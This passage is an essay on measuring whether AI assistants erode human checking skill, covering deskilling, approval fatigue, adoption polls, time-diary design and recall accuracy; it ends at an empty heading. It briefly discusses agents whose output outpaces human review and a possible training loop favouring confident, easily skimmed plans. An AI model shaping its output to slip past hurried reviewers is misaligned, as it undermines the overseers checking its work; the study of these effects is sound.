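# Measuring how AI assistants reallocate human time, skill practice and attention

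## Why checking AI depends on human practice

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot that write text, answer questions and produce computer code on request. Many now also work as agents, carrying out a long series of steps toward a goal set by a person, opening files and running other software along the way. Assistants and agents make mistakes, so a person usually checks their work. People who hand work to AI spend their time differently and may lose some of the practice that made them good at checking, but whether their checks become less reliable as a result is still an open question.

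Suppose an engineer at a card-payment company used to spend most of her day writing and debugging code, and about an hour reviewing colleagues' changes. Since the company bought an AI coding agent, the agent has written most of the code, and she reads its changes and approves or rejects them. The agent submits a change that retries a payment whenever the bank's reply fails to arrive. The code is tidy and passes every test, but it will charge some customers twice, because the bank may have accepted the payment even if its reply never arrived. An engineer who has traced that sort of fault before would probably spot the problem in a minute, but one who hasn't might well approve the change.

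Her review is a form of oversight, which means people checking, correcting or stopping what an AI system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight in much the same way. Her review is also a judgement task, meaning work, such as reading a medical scan, in which a person must weigh evidence and decide whether something is right. Practice is time a person spends doing a task herself in a way that maintains or builds the skill, so an hour at the desk does not automatically count. Unaided performance is how well she does the task when the AI is not available, and deskilling is a fall in unaided performance among people who once had the skill. A new graduate who never learns to recognise a double charge has therefore not been deskilled, but the company faces the same risk of missed errors. Mitchell and colleagues worry about that case too.

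### Four links, and how each can fail

The worry is really a chain of four claims:

1. People use AI for work they used to do themselves.
2. Their time moves, away from that work and toward something else.
3. Some of the lost hours exercised judgement, and nothing makes up for them.
4. With less practice, people get worse at checking AI output unaided.

AI use can be too light to matter. If the engineer only asks an assistant for the name of a function twice a week, her workday doesn't change.

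Heavy use of an AI agent does not guarantee a large change in how people spend their time. A user who saves minutes on typing may spend them reading what the agent typed. People can also spend their hours differently without changing how much they use their judgement. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, reports from a Gallup survey that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in mental effort.

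The claim about lost practice is the least certain. If the engineer stops writing routine code and spends the afternoon deciding how the payment system should recover from an outage, she is practising harder judgements and may become more skilled. Reviewing AI output could also be good practice. An agent can give her more changes to review in a day than her colleagues used to produce in a week. If she reads them closely and later learns which of her decisions were wrong, she might become a better reviewer than she was before. If she skims them, or never hears that a bug she missed charged customers twice, she will learn very little from the same hour of work. A study that records both kinds of hour as "code review" will miss this difference.

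Finally, the engineer may keep her debugging skill even without practice, and after fifteen years of debugging she probably would not lose it in six months. She may also have other help, such as a second AI system that checks the first one's code for errors. In that case, a decline in her unaided performance would still be real, but it would not harm the company until both systems missed the same fault.

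Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for the whole chain. If researchers find that engineers with an agent write less code, they have learned how the engineers' use of time changed, but not whether their skill did. If researchers find that heavy AI users score worse on an unaided review test, they still have to rule out that weaker reviewers rely on AI more in the first place. Testing the whole chain requires repeatedly measuring use, time, practice and unaided performance in the same people.

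### Bainbridge's operators

The argument predates AI assistants by four decades. *Ironies of automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, points out that designers who want to eliminate the human operator always leave behind the tasks they cannot think how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody has planned support for. Above all, the operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

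Operators who take over from an automated system need manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to work out what has failed. Bainbridge pointed to studies of operators moving a plant's output from one level to another. Experienced operators made very few adjustments and the output moved smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a once-experienced operator who has since only monitored may now perform like an inexperienced one and make the process oscillate. Operators also usually have to take over when something is already wrong and the remedy is unusual, which requires more skill than the job did before automation.

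The point about operators applies fairly well to the payments engineer. Writing a hundred ordinary retry functions is dull, but it is how she learned to recognize a faulty one. The agent now writes the ordinary functions and leaves her to spot the faulty one.

The comparison is imperfect because a control-room operator may go months without touching the process, whereas the engineer sees code all day. Her job also has no manual skill comparable to adjusting a valve, but research on airline pilots suggests that this second difference does not protect her, because the skills that faded in pilots are the ones code review requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports Casner and colleagues' (2014) finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact, but that they got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding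 what to do next.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reports no new experiment.

In outline, the argument is that developers cannot test an agent against every situation in advance, because agents are meant to handle situations nobody listed. Reading only the finished result misses errors, so someone has to follow the agent while it works. But the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. After enough requests, people develop approval fatigue: they stop looking at what they are approving and rely on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct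 if it passed its tests, though faulty code can pass. Meanwhile, these developers get fewer occasions to seek evidence and doubt a conclusion, which is how judgement develops, so they bring less judgement to the next review.

AI companies commonly train models on human feedback and often evaluate deployed agents by how users respond to them. In that data, a tired reviewer's quick approval looks the same as a careful one. Training could therefore favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but do not show it happening.

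Mitchell and colleagues' case combines two problems, fatigue and deskilling, that need to be measured separately. A break or a night's sleep restores a fatigued reviewer but not a deskilled one. Fatigue should show up within a working day, as reviews get shorter while approvals stay just as frequent. Detecting deskilling requires testing reviewers without the AI. The proposed remedies reflect this distinction, with breaks and rotations for fatigue and regular work without AI for deskilling, but much of the research they cite concerns attention and trust in the moment.

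They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a plan, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. This is a decent reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it does not show that adaptation will fail.

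According to Margondai and colleagues, there is little field evidence of lasting skill loss. They count one contested observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, the precedent from aviation, and a set of small or correlational findings. In one of the small studies, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connectivity in those using a language model. Mitchell and colleagues count this result in support of their position, but Margondai and colleagues call it suggestive at most, noting that other researchers have since published a critique of the study's analysis and reporting.

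Margondai and colleagues also list evidence that points the other way. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' skills. A third, of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, linked technology use to a lower risk of cognitive impairment. That last result has little bearing on the engineer, because healthy people may simply use more technology, and catching a subtle fault in payment code takes far more than avoiding cognitive impairment. The calculator studies are more relevant, but a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. Margondai and colleagues make the same point, arguing that earlier tools took over storage and arithmetic but left the composing of thought to the person, while generative AI takes over the composing too. They call this a hypothesis with weak early support, which seems right. Mitchell and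 colleagues describe a plausible mechanism but state it with more confidence than the evidence so far supports.

### How many people use AI, and why the number is not enough

The first claim in the chain clearly holds for many people. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in which the share of US adults using AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* puts daily use at 24% in a survey from 17 to 23 February 2026, including 4% who use chatbots "almost constantly". Another 25% used them less often and 51% not at all. Pew's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* reports that daily use was most common among people aged 30 to 49, at 34%, compared with 7% of those 65 and over.

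The wording of the questions probably explains why 24% of adults counted as daily users in February but only 8% used AI on six or more days a week in March. Pew asked people how often they use chatbots, while Epoch AI and Ipsos asked on how many days of the past week they had used an AI service. Many people who think of themselves as daily users probably skip a few days.

Newer polls do not extend the six-day series. Epoch AI began a monthly tracker with 2,015 adults in October, but the top answer in its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) is now "5 or more days". The share of employees who use AI at work depends on the period measured. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* covers a February Gallup survey in which half of employees had used AI at work at some point in the year and 28% used it daily or weekly. Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is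 changing the workplace*, reports the same 28% for at least weekly use, from a study by Gallup and two other organisations.

Adoption rates don't measure practice, because they count people rather than hours. Someone who barely uses AI still counts as a user. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports both measures from a national tracker. In May 2026, 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs, but that use accounted for only 6.3% of all work hours. If those users work about as long as everyone else, each uses it for roughly five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. That is enough time to affect someone's skills, depending on which part of their work those hours cover.

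The payments engineer has the agent write each change and then approves it. A colleague of hers writes his own changes and asks the agent to find fault with them. Both use AI every day for about the same number of hours, and they would give identical answers in a poll about their AI use. But he is getting more practice than he did before they had the agent, while she is probably getting less.

Some polls get a little closer. In Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of employed people who use it at work and created new ones for 21%, but a replaced task might be formatting a spreadsheet or deciding whether a loan is sound. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found that 39% of users feel they are growing too dependent on AI for answers, but this doesn't measure their skill. In a July poll, Ipsos (2026) asked workers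 how much they edit what AI produces. That is probably the best of these questions, but the answers can't distinguish someone who fixes the commas from someone who catches the double charge. To tell the two engineers apart, a researcher would need to know what each did during the hour, and in what order.

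## How a time diary records a day, and how it could record AI use

A time diary records everything a person did over a day, in order, with start and end times. Researchers have collected them since the 1910s, and in the 1960s the Hungarian sociologist Sandor Szalai led a study of 12 countries that established the basic design. According to *The need for time-use diary (TUD) data*, a talk on the method, Szalai's diaries had separately timed fields for what people were mainly doing, what else they were doing, where they were and who was with them. European diaries still build on those four fields.

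### Filling in the European diary

The *Harmonised European Time Use Surveys (HETUS) 2018 Guidelines* (2019), from the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, give national surveys a common design. An interviewer leaves paper diaries for every household member aged ten or over, and each person fills in one weekday and one weekend day. The diary covers 24 hours from 4 a.m. in 144 lines, one for every ten minutes.

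On each line, people write their main activity (the primary activity) in their own words, then anything else they were doing at the same time (the secondary activity). They also tick a box if they used a computer, smart device, online tool or something similar. They write where they were or how they were travelling, and tick who was with them. Eurostat recommends filling in the diary now and then during the day rather than all at once at the end.

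National versions differ a little. *A validation study of the Eurostat harmonised European time use study (HETUS)* (Harms, Gershuny and colleagues, 2019) tested the British version against wearable cameras. That version has a sixth field for how much people enjoyed each part of the day, and room for up to three secondary activities at once. Eurostat decided that an enjoyment column would be too much work for most people, so its diary ends with a few questions instead, such as which activity was the most stressful.

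A coder then turns the words into numbers. "Cooked supper" becomes 311, food preparation and baking, which falls under 31 (food management) and 3 (household and family care). Eurostat's list has 116 of these three-digit codes, while the British version has about 250 codes, which are more detailed.

Coders can enter only one main activity per slot, so they need rules for choosing it. If a woman writes that she had supper and talked with her family, they choose supper, because the meal was presumably why the family was talking. They usually choose whichever activity took longer, but they would choose cooking over listening to the radio even if the radio was on for longer, because cooking takes more concentration.

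Finally, the coder marks where each episode starts and ends. An episode is a stretch of the day during which nothing recorded in the diary changes. If someone watches television from 7 to 8 p.m. and her son joins her at 7:30, the coder marks two episodes, because the people with her changed even though her activity didn't.

Coding the entries makes paper diaries expensive. Online diaries can avoid much of this cost by letting people choose their activities from menus. *Time Use Survey 2025-2026*, from France's statistics office INSEE, describes a diary divided into ten-minute intervals that people can fill in on paper, on a phone or on a computer.

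### Reconstructing yesterday by telephone

The American Time Use Survey collects its diaries by interview. According to NORC's *American Time Use Survey testing mode effects between web and telephone*, interviewers have phoned people since 2003 and asked them to go through the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement B* describes a fairly free conversation in which the interviewer fills in the diary grid and asks for more detail when an answer is too vague to code. The interviewer then asks set questions about childcare, paid work, volunteering and eldercare.

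Each interview covers the previous day, so interviewers cannot collect data for missed days later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown* reports that interviews stopped from 1 October to 12 November 2025, so the survey has no data for any day from 30 September to 11 November.

An interviewer can ask about a missing hour, which a paper booklet can't do. But the American diary does not routinely record secondary activities. This is a serious drawback for studying AI, because someone who chatted with an AI assistant while cooking will probably report only the cooking. *Time-Use Survey* (2004), a history of the survey's development, describes a long debate about secondary activities at an early conference. Most participants agreed that the information would be valuable in theory, but disagreed about whether people could report it accurately and what it would mean.

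### From one person's day to a national average

Time-use statistics usually average over everyone, including people who did not do the activity at all. The average therefore has two parts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* lists "percent engaged" alongside average hours as a key measure:

average minutes = share of people who did it × mean minutes among those who did

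Song and Hong (2026), in *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries*, analysed three-day diaries from 8,089 Korean adults. Gaming averaged 6.3 minutes a day, but only 11.1% of people recorded any. Those who did averaged about 57 minutes a day (6.3 ÷ 0.111), so the overall average describes hardly anyone's gaming time.

An average for AI use could mislead in the same way. The average is ten minutes a day whether a tenth of workers use AI for 100 minutes or half of them use it for 20. Lost practice is a much bigger worry in the first case, where the use is concentrated in fewer people.

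A time diary assigns each of the day's 1,440 minutes to exactly one primary activity, so if people spend half an hour more on one activity, they must spend half an hour less on others. This makes diaries good at measuring displacement, which is the loss of time for one activity because another has taken it. Recall questions, which ask how much time someone usually spends on an activity, don't have a fixed total, and a person's answers about work, sleep, television and housework can easily add up to 26 hours a day. A diary's fixed total shows that other activities lost half an hour, but researchers still have to work out why.

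This rule doesn't apply to secondary activities. Someone who cooks for an hour with the radio on does two hours of activity in one hour. Song and Hong therefore used only primary activities.

### "Never" or "not that day"

In the Korean diaries, 88.9% of adults recorded no gaming, but the data don't distinguish between the possible reasons. Some of these adults never play games. Others might play only on Saturdays, and 43.7% of the sample had no weekend day among their three diary days. Each slot lasted 15 minutes, so a quick game on a phone could also go unrecorded.

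Zeros of this kind do little to distort a national average if the survey spreads its diary days evenly over the year, because it will catch some occasional players on days they play. But the zeros are misleading when a researcher sorts individuals into types, as a study of AI use and skill probably would.

Song and Hong show how this can go wrong. Researchers often compare how people divide their days by taking logarithms of the ratios between activities. Zero has no logarithm, so they replace each zero with a small positive number. In Song and Hong's main analysis, the replacement for gaming was about 0.43 minutes a day, but the smallest nonzero amount anyone could record was 5 minutes a day (one 15-minute slot in three days). As a result, the 7,194 people who recorded no gaming were at practically the same point, with a gap between them and everyone who recorded some.

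Song and Hong then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of similar people. Whether they asked for two groups or eight, the method separated people who had recorded gaming from people who hadn't. The groups looked very convincing, because with five groups the usual index of how clearly people belong to one group or another was 0.994 out of 1. Even when they raised the replacement value to 5 minutes, which closed the gap, a two-group analysis still largely reproduced the split. They recommend checking every group against the original diaries before naming it.

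A researcher could easily make this mistake with AI by labeling people "users" and "non-users" when the two groups differ mainly in which days the diary covered. Someone who uses AI on one workday in five, at random, has an 80% chance of recording no use in a diary that covers one workday, and about a 51% chance in one that covers three. If AI use does weaken people's skills, counting these people as non-users would make the effect look smaller than it is. Asking whether someone ever uses AI would help, because it separates many of the people who never use it from those who didn't use it that day.

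### Why AI fits badly

Activity codes describe what people do, and AI is a means of doing it. A student who gets a chatbot to explain photosynthesis is doing homework, and a father who asks one for a recipe is cooking. None of Eurostat's 116 codes is for using AI. If one were added, an hour of AI-assisted homework would no longer be coded as homework and would look like a loss of study time. Eurostat had the same problem with computers and added a separate column for them, which is a better solution than a new code. But that column has one tick for computers, phones, the internet and anything similar. Many office workers would already have ticked it all day in 2019, so it can't show whether they have started using AI since.

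Prompts are also shorter than a slot. Gershuny, Harms and colleagues (2017), in *CAPTURE24*, note that activities lasting less than five minutes sometimes don't appear in a ten-minute diary. Suppose the payments engineer spends five minutes of an afternoon typing ten 30-second prompts, each in a different slot. If she leaves them out as too trivial, the diary shows no AI use, but if she ticks an AI box for every slot in which she sent one, it shows 100 minutes. Harms and colleagues had a similar problem with eating, which took 54 minutes a day as a main activity. Counting every slot in which people ate anything gave 115 minutes, which they recognise as an overestimate.

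An agent can also work while its user does something else. Diaries have never had a good way to record this, even for older machines. Eurostat's laundry code covers loading and unloading the washing machine, but not the hour in between. That is reasonable for laundry, because a washing machine doesn't need supervision, but an agent may stop to ask for permission or do something its user needs to undo.

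Childcare is a closer comparison, because someone with an agent running in the background is a bit like a parent with a child in the next room, who can do something else but may have to step in. *The need for time-use diary (TUD) data* reports that adults in a 2023 British survey averaged 30 minutes a day of childcare as a main activity, another 31 minutes as a secondary activity, and a further 166 minutes doing other things with a child present. The talk warns against adding these up, since being on hand is quite different from bathing a toddler. But a diary with only a main-activity column would have missed both the secondary childcare and the time spent with a child present.

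People do not always know that they are using AI, such as when a search engine puts a generated answer above its results. *Measuring AI through Household Surveys* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, recommends asking specifically about conscious use. This is sensible because people can't report use they didn't notice, but it means a diary will undercount AI use.

### Whether any official survey records AI use

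As of early December 2026, no official time-use diary appears to record AI use. The United States plans to start in January 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proposed Information Collection ATUS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions* (2026) opened the plan to public comment from 10 July to 8 September.

The District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes the proposal, under which interviewers would ask the new questions for two years. The answers would show whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use varies between demographic groups and occupations, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure. According to the proposal, no federal survey currently links people's AI use to a detailed record of their activities. In July, the Bureau still needed clearance from the Office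 of Management and Budget, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026).

If interviewers ask about AI use for each activity in the diary, researchers will be able to see that someone used it during an hour of homework. A single question at the end would only let them compare the days of people who use AI with the days of people who don't. The Bureau wants to learn "when, how, and for which tasks" people use AI, and learning when seems to require asking about each activity.

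The questions also come rather late. Many US employees already use AI at work, so the new data will contain no "before" for them.

### Coding the engineer's afternoon

Suppose the payments engineer keeps a European diary on a Tuesday. Under its instructions, she does "not need to record" what she does during working time. She writes "work" at 1 p.m., draws an arrow down to 5 p.m. and ticks the device column, except during a whiteboard meeting. She sits among colleagues all afternoon, so her place and company don't change. The coder enters code 111 (working time) for all four hours. That code also covers short breaks and personal phone calls, and the coder would have used it even if she had described every task in detail.

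The last three columns below are illustrative and are not part of any official survey. They record who produced the first draft of her work, who judged it, and whether an agent was running in the background.

| Time | What she did | Standard code | Device | First draft | Judged by | Agent in background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13:00–13:20 | Told the agent what to build | 111 | Yes | None yet | Nobody yet | No |
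| 13:20–14:00 | Planned for outages with colleagues at a whiteboard | 111 | No | Her and colleagues | Her and colleagues | Yes |
| 14:00–14:50 | Read the agent's change and found a double charge | 111 | Yes | AI | Her | No |
| 14:50–15:40 | Traced a failed refund herself | 111 | Yes | Her | Her | Yes |
| 15:40–16:10 | Approved agent changes because a second AI had passed them | 111 | Yes | AI | AI | No |
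| 16:10–17:00 | Reviewed a colleague's code | 111 | Yes | Colleague | Her | Yes |

The standard scheme records 240 minutes of work. It would have recorded the same before the company bought the agent, when she wrote most of the code herself, so comparing the two afternoons would show no displacement. The device column doesn't help either, because its only gap is during the whiteboard meeting, when an agent was building something for her.

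The extra columns show that she spent 80 minutes of the afternoon on work that AI had drafted. She judged it herself for 50 of those minutes and relied on a second AI's verdict for the other 30. She also spent 140 minutes judging work that people had produced, including her own. An agent ran in the background for 140 minutes, which a researcher must count separately from the day's 1,440 minutes because the diarist was doing something else at the time.

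These columns would also distinguish her from a colleague who writes his own code and asks the agent to find faults in it. The standard scheme records both afternoons the same way. With the new columns, he would list himself as the writer of the first draft, and both himself and the AI as judges.

The standard diary can still show time moving out of work. If the agent let her go home at four to play with her children, an hour would move from code 111 to childcare, and the diary would show this without extra columns.

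National surveys could add something like this while still following the European standard. Eurostat lets countries add columns and subdivide codes as long as each new code fits inside exactly one existing code. Its example is Finland, which could separate saunas from other washing. A country could split code 111 into writing, reviewing and meetings in the same way. The Hungarian Central Statistical Office already goes beyond the standard by recording for whom people did each activity.

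Filling in three more columns on 144 lines would be a lot of work, however, and Eurostat rejected a single enjoyment column for that reason. An online diary could ask who drafted and who judged only when someone reports using AI. It would have to ask about background agents separately, because someone working at a whiteboard while an agent runs would probably say she wasn't using AI.

Extra columns also create extra episodes. The engineer's afternoon has three episodes in the standard scheme and six in the expanded one, although she did the same things. A researcher who counts episodes to see whether AI is breaking up people's days must use the same columns in the earlier and later diaries.

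The "judged by" column has a more serious weakness, because it depends on what she thinks she did. She would write "me" after reading the agent's change line by line, and might well write the same after skimming it for two minutes and clicking approve.

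## How accurate people's reports of their time are

People may accurately report how long a task took even when they misdescribe what they did, as when a reviewer skims a change for two minutes and writes that she judged it herself. Researchers have found that the accuracy of reported times depends heavily on the question. People do fairly well when they go through one particular day, and worse on recall questions about what they usually do. Counterfactual questions ask how long work would have taken without AI. In a trial that checked the answers against measured times, people were wrong even about whether AI had saved or added time.

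### What people did yesterday

Checking a diary requires a second record of the same day. In the CAPTURE-24 project, Harms and colleagues recruited 148 volunteers in Oxfordshire. For one day, the volunteers filled in the British version of the European diary while wearing a camera and an accelerometer, a wrist sensor that records movement. The camera took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds, without sound. Within four days, each volunteer met an interviewer, deleted any pictures they wanted to keep private, and explained what they had been doing in the rest. A coder used the same set of activity codes for the diaries and the pictures, coding them about four months apart with no way to match a diary to its pictures. Usable diary and camera records came from 131 people, and 124 of them also had a usable day of movement data.

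Average times in the diaries and the camera records agreed well. Harms and colleagues sorted the day into ten broad activities, and for eight of them, including paid work, unpaid work and travel, the diary average was within 10% of the camera average. The averages for physical activity differed by 18%, but that difference was not statistically significant. The only large difference was in eating, which averaged 72 minutes a day in the diaries and 54 in the camera records.

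Individual diaries were less exact. When Harms and colleagues compared each person's diary with that person's pictures, they found statistically significant differences in four of the ten activities. We can't infer much from this about how far off a single diary can be, because their test looks for errors that lean the same way in most people. If one person records an hour too much work and another records an hour too little, their errors cancel out.

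Comparing the records slot by slot gives a better idea of the diary's accuracy. In a quarter of the ten-minute slots, the diary and the camera record showed different broad activities, which adds up to six hours of a 24-hour day. Many of these mismatches are probably errors in timing. If someone ate lunch from 12:40 to 1:10 and wrote down 1:00 to 1:30, four slots would be wrong even though the length of lunch was right.

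The wrist sensor data give some reassurance that people reported the timing of their activities accurately, because nobody has to interpret what the sensor records. The activities in the diaries accounted for 41% of the variation in movement between time slots, those in the camera records for 44%, and both together for 45%. If people had often put their runs and naps at the wrong time of day, the diaries would have accounted for much less of the variation than the camera records.

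### Why eating went wrong

The gap in eating came mostly from the coding rules. A person who has breakfast with her family thinks of it as one event, so she writes "breakfast" as the main activity and "talking" as the secondary one. The camera coder counted anything that lasted three pictures in a row, or about a minute, as a separate activity, so the same breakfast could become several short bouts of eating, with chatting, email and the newspaper in between.

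The two versions give very different totals, especially for activities people often do alongside others, though neither is wrong. In the camera records, counting every slot with any eating in it more than doubled the total for eating. The same change raised television from 64 minutes to 101 and reading from 30 to 43.

When people use AI at work, they are almost by definition doing something else at the same time. If a survey changed from one year to the next how it records simultaneous activities, the change could easily look like a sharp rise or fall in AI use.

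Diaries also leave out many short activities. *Developing a Method to Test the Validity of 24 Hour Time Use Diaries* (Kelly, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reports a pilot for CAPTURE-24 in which 14 people recorded an average of 19.2 activities a day in their diaries. The average rose to 41.1 when they went through their camera pictures with an interviewer. The camera records also showed 52 minutes of hobbies and computing, compared with 26 in the diaries, and showed 11 people doing something in that category, compared with seven in the diaries.

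Kelly and colleagues think much of the computer time missing from the diaries was recorded as television, because people who watched programmes on a computer wrote "television", while the coder looking at the pictures saw a computer. The combined totals for the two categories were close, at 127 minutes in the diaries and 137 in the camera records. With only 14 people, none of these differences was statistically significant.

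Omissions of very short activities are harder to correct than errors in start and finish times. The latter tend to cancel out, because some people round a 34-minute lunch down to 30 minutes and others round a 36-minute lunch up to 40. But diarists nearly always record a 30-second prompt in a ten-minute slot as part of the surrounding work, so recruiting more of them doesn't correct the undercount.

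### What the camera test leaves open

The volunteers were not typical of Britain. Of those with usable records, 72% had been to university, compared with 28% of the population, and 74 of the 131 were under 40. Harms and colleagues report no sign that accuracy varied with education. But people who agree to wear a camera all day may keep unusually careful diaries, and most diarists in a national survey don't expect anyone to check theirs.

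The camera record was not entirely independent of the diarists either, because they explained their own pictures. It also wasn't always better than the diary. One pilot participant appeared to sleep more in the camera record than in the diary, which listed much of that time as reading in bed. Some volunteers also took the camera off to write emails or handle confidential information, which is when many office workers would be using AI.

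CAPTURE-24 is good evidence that diaries measure the length of the working day. Its biggest gap for a study of AI is that it treated paid work as a single activity, so it did not test whether people can say how they divided their working time between writing code and checking it.

### What people usually do

Recall questions such as "How many hours a week do you spend on this?" take seconds to answer, much less time than keeping a diary. But answering properly would mean remembering every occasion, estimating how long each one lasted and adding them up. Most people presumably guess, and the guess may lean toward what they would like to be true. Harms and colleagues report that questionnaires about exercise give roughly double the real amount, whereas the diaries in their study came much closer to the camera record.

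The same pressure could distort reports of AI use in either direction. An employee whose manager wants everyone to use AI has a reason to overstate their use, and a student whose teacher has banned it has a reason to understate it.

The largest body of evidence on how accurately people recall their technology use comes from phones. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies Between Logged and Self-Reported Digital…*, combined 44 studies that had both people's own estimates and usage logs, which devices or services record automatically. Across 66 comparisons, the correlation between the two was 0.38. If the logs are right, people's estimates explain only about 14% of the differences in how much they use their devices (0.38² ≈ 0.14).

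Parry and colleagues also compared average estimates with logged averages in 49 cases. Only three estimates (6%) fell within 5% of the logged average, while 23 were too high and 23 too low. These are group averages, so individual answers must often have been further off. Because overestimates and underestimates were equally common, researchers can't correct recall answers by subtracting a standard percentage.

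One small study among them shows that people's reports can correlate closely with logged use and still be inaccurate. Its 45 participants estimated an average of 73 minutes of use, about 18 times the four minutes logged. Yet the correlation was 0.87, the highest in the collection. Participants who reported using the device more generally did use it more, so a researcher could have used their answers to rank them by use, but not to determine how much time they spent.

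Most of the comparisons covered phone use and only one covered computer use, so they are an imperfect guide to AI use at a desk. The logs can also be wrong, since some count apps running in the background as being in use.

If people's reports of their AI use had a correlation of only 0.38 with their actual use, a study would need many more participants to detect a link between AI use and skill. Suppose that heavier AI use goes with weaker unaided performance, with a true correlation of −0.5. Researchers relying on these reports would see a correlation of only about −0.19 (0.38 × −0.5). To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 215 people, rather than the 29 needed with accurate measurements. This calculation assumes that the errors in people's reports are unrelated to their skill.

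### Recent and specific questions do better

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, compared how much screen time 495 American adolescents reported with three weeks of logs from their Android phones. For social media, 31% reported at least half an hour a day less than the log showed, and 22% reported at least half an hour more. Those who under-reported tended to have lower vocabulary scores, even after Zhao and colleagues adjusted for age, family income and parents' education.

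If something similar happens with AI, people with weaker skills would more often be mistaken for light users, which would hide any harm from heavy use. The pattern may not carry over from teenagers and social media to adults and AI, but a study that relies on recall questions would have to check.

In the same study, how closely adolescents' reports matched the phone log depended on the period they were asked about. Their reports of total screen time correlated with the log at 0.45 when they described the three weeks it covered, but at only 0.18 when they described a typical day over the past year. Changes in their habits may explain some of that drop, because the log did not cover the other 49 weeks. Reports of social media use alone had higher correlations, at 0.64 for the three weeks and 0.50 for the past year.

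Averages were again much more accurate than individual answers. The adolescents' average estimate for the three weeks was 4.73 hours a day, and the logged average was 4.89. Comparing only these averages would hide the errors in individual answers.

Participants reported gaming for 2.48 hours a day, but their phones logged 0.52, and the two measures were practically uncorrelated. By their own account, only about a third of their gaming was on phones, so much of the gap reflects time on consoles and computers, which the phone could not record, rather than misreporting.

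Researchers studying AI use should therefore ask people about last week and about a particular use, such as "reading code that AI wrote", rather than how much they generally use AI.

### How long it would have taken without AI

Counterfactual questions are harder still, because people can't remember something that never happened. The engineer can remember the three hours she spent on a task with her agent, but she has to imagine doing it alone before she can compare the two.

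Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested answers of this kind in a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developer could use AI on each task.

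The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. AI was available for 136 of them, and the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They didn't have to use AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a 39% saving and 54 machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

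The 19% comes from a regression that allows for how hard each task was:

log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI) + error

The percentage change in time from AI is then e^b − 1, so a b of about 0.17 gives 19%. The adjustment matters because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly longer. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Before the adjustment, the tasks done with AI took 34% longer.

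### The developers knew how long they had worked

The trial's main outcome was self-reported. Developers wrote down how long they had spent on each task, both before and after another developer reviewed it. Errors in those times could have produced a false slowdown, so Becker and colleagues repeated the analysis using the length of the developers' screen recordings, for the tasks that had them. The slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own times for the same tasks.

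The same people reported their time accurately enough to reveal a slowdown, but they misjudged AI's effect and believed it had sped them up. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it.

The form of the question may have contributed, since each developer gave one overall figure at the end of the study, sometimes weeks after finishing their last task. AI may also have made the work feel easier without making it shorter. One developer said tasks with AI felt like less effort, although another noticed no difference.

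One participant's wrong answer can change a study's finding. Becker and colleagues found that the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told them that an earlier answer was wrong and the correct figure was more than 100 hours. Including that developer in the over-50-hours group would have reduced the group's apparent speedup to roughly zero.

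### What the recordings showed

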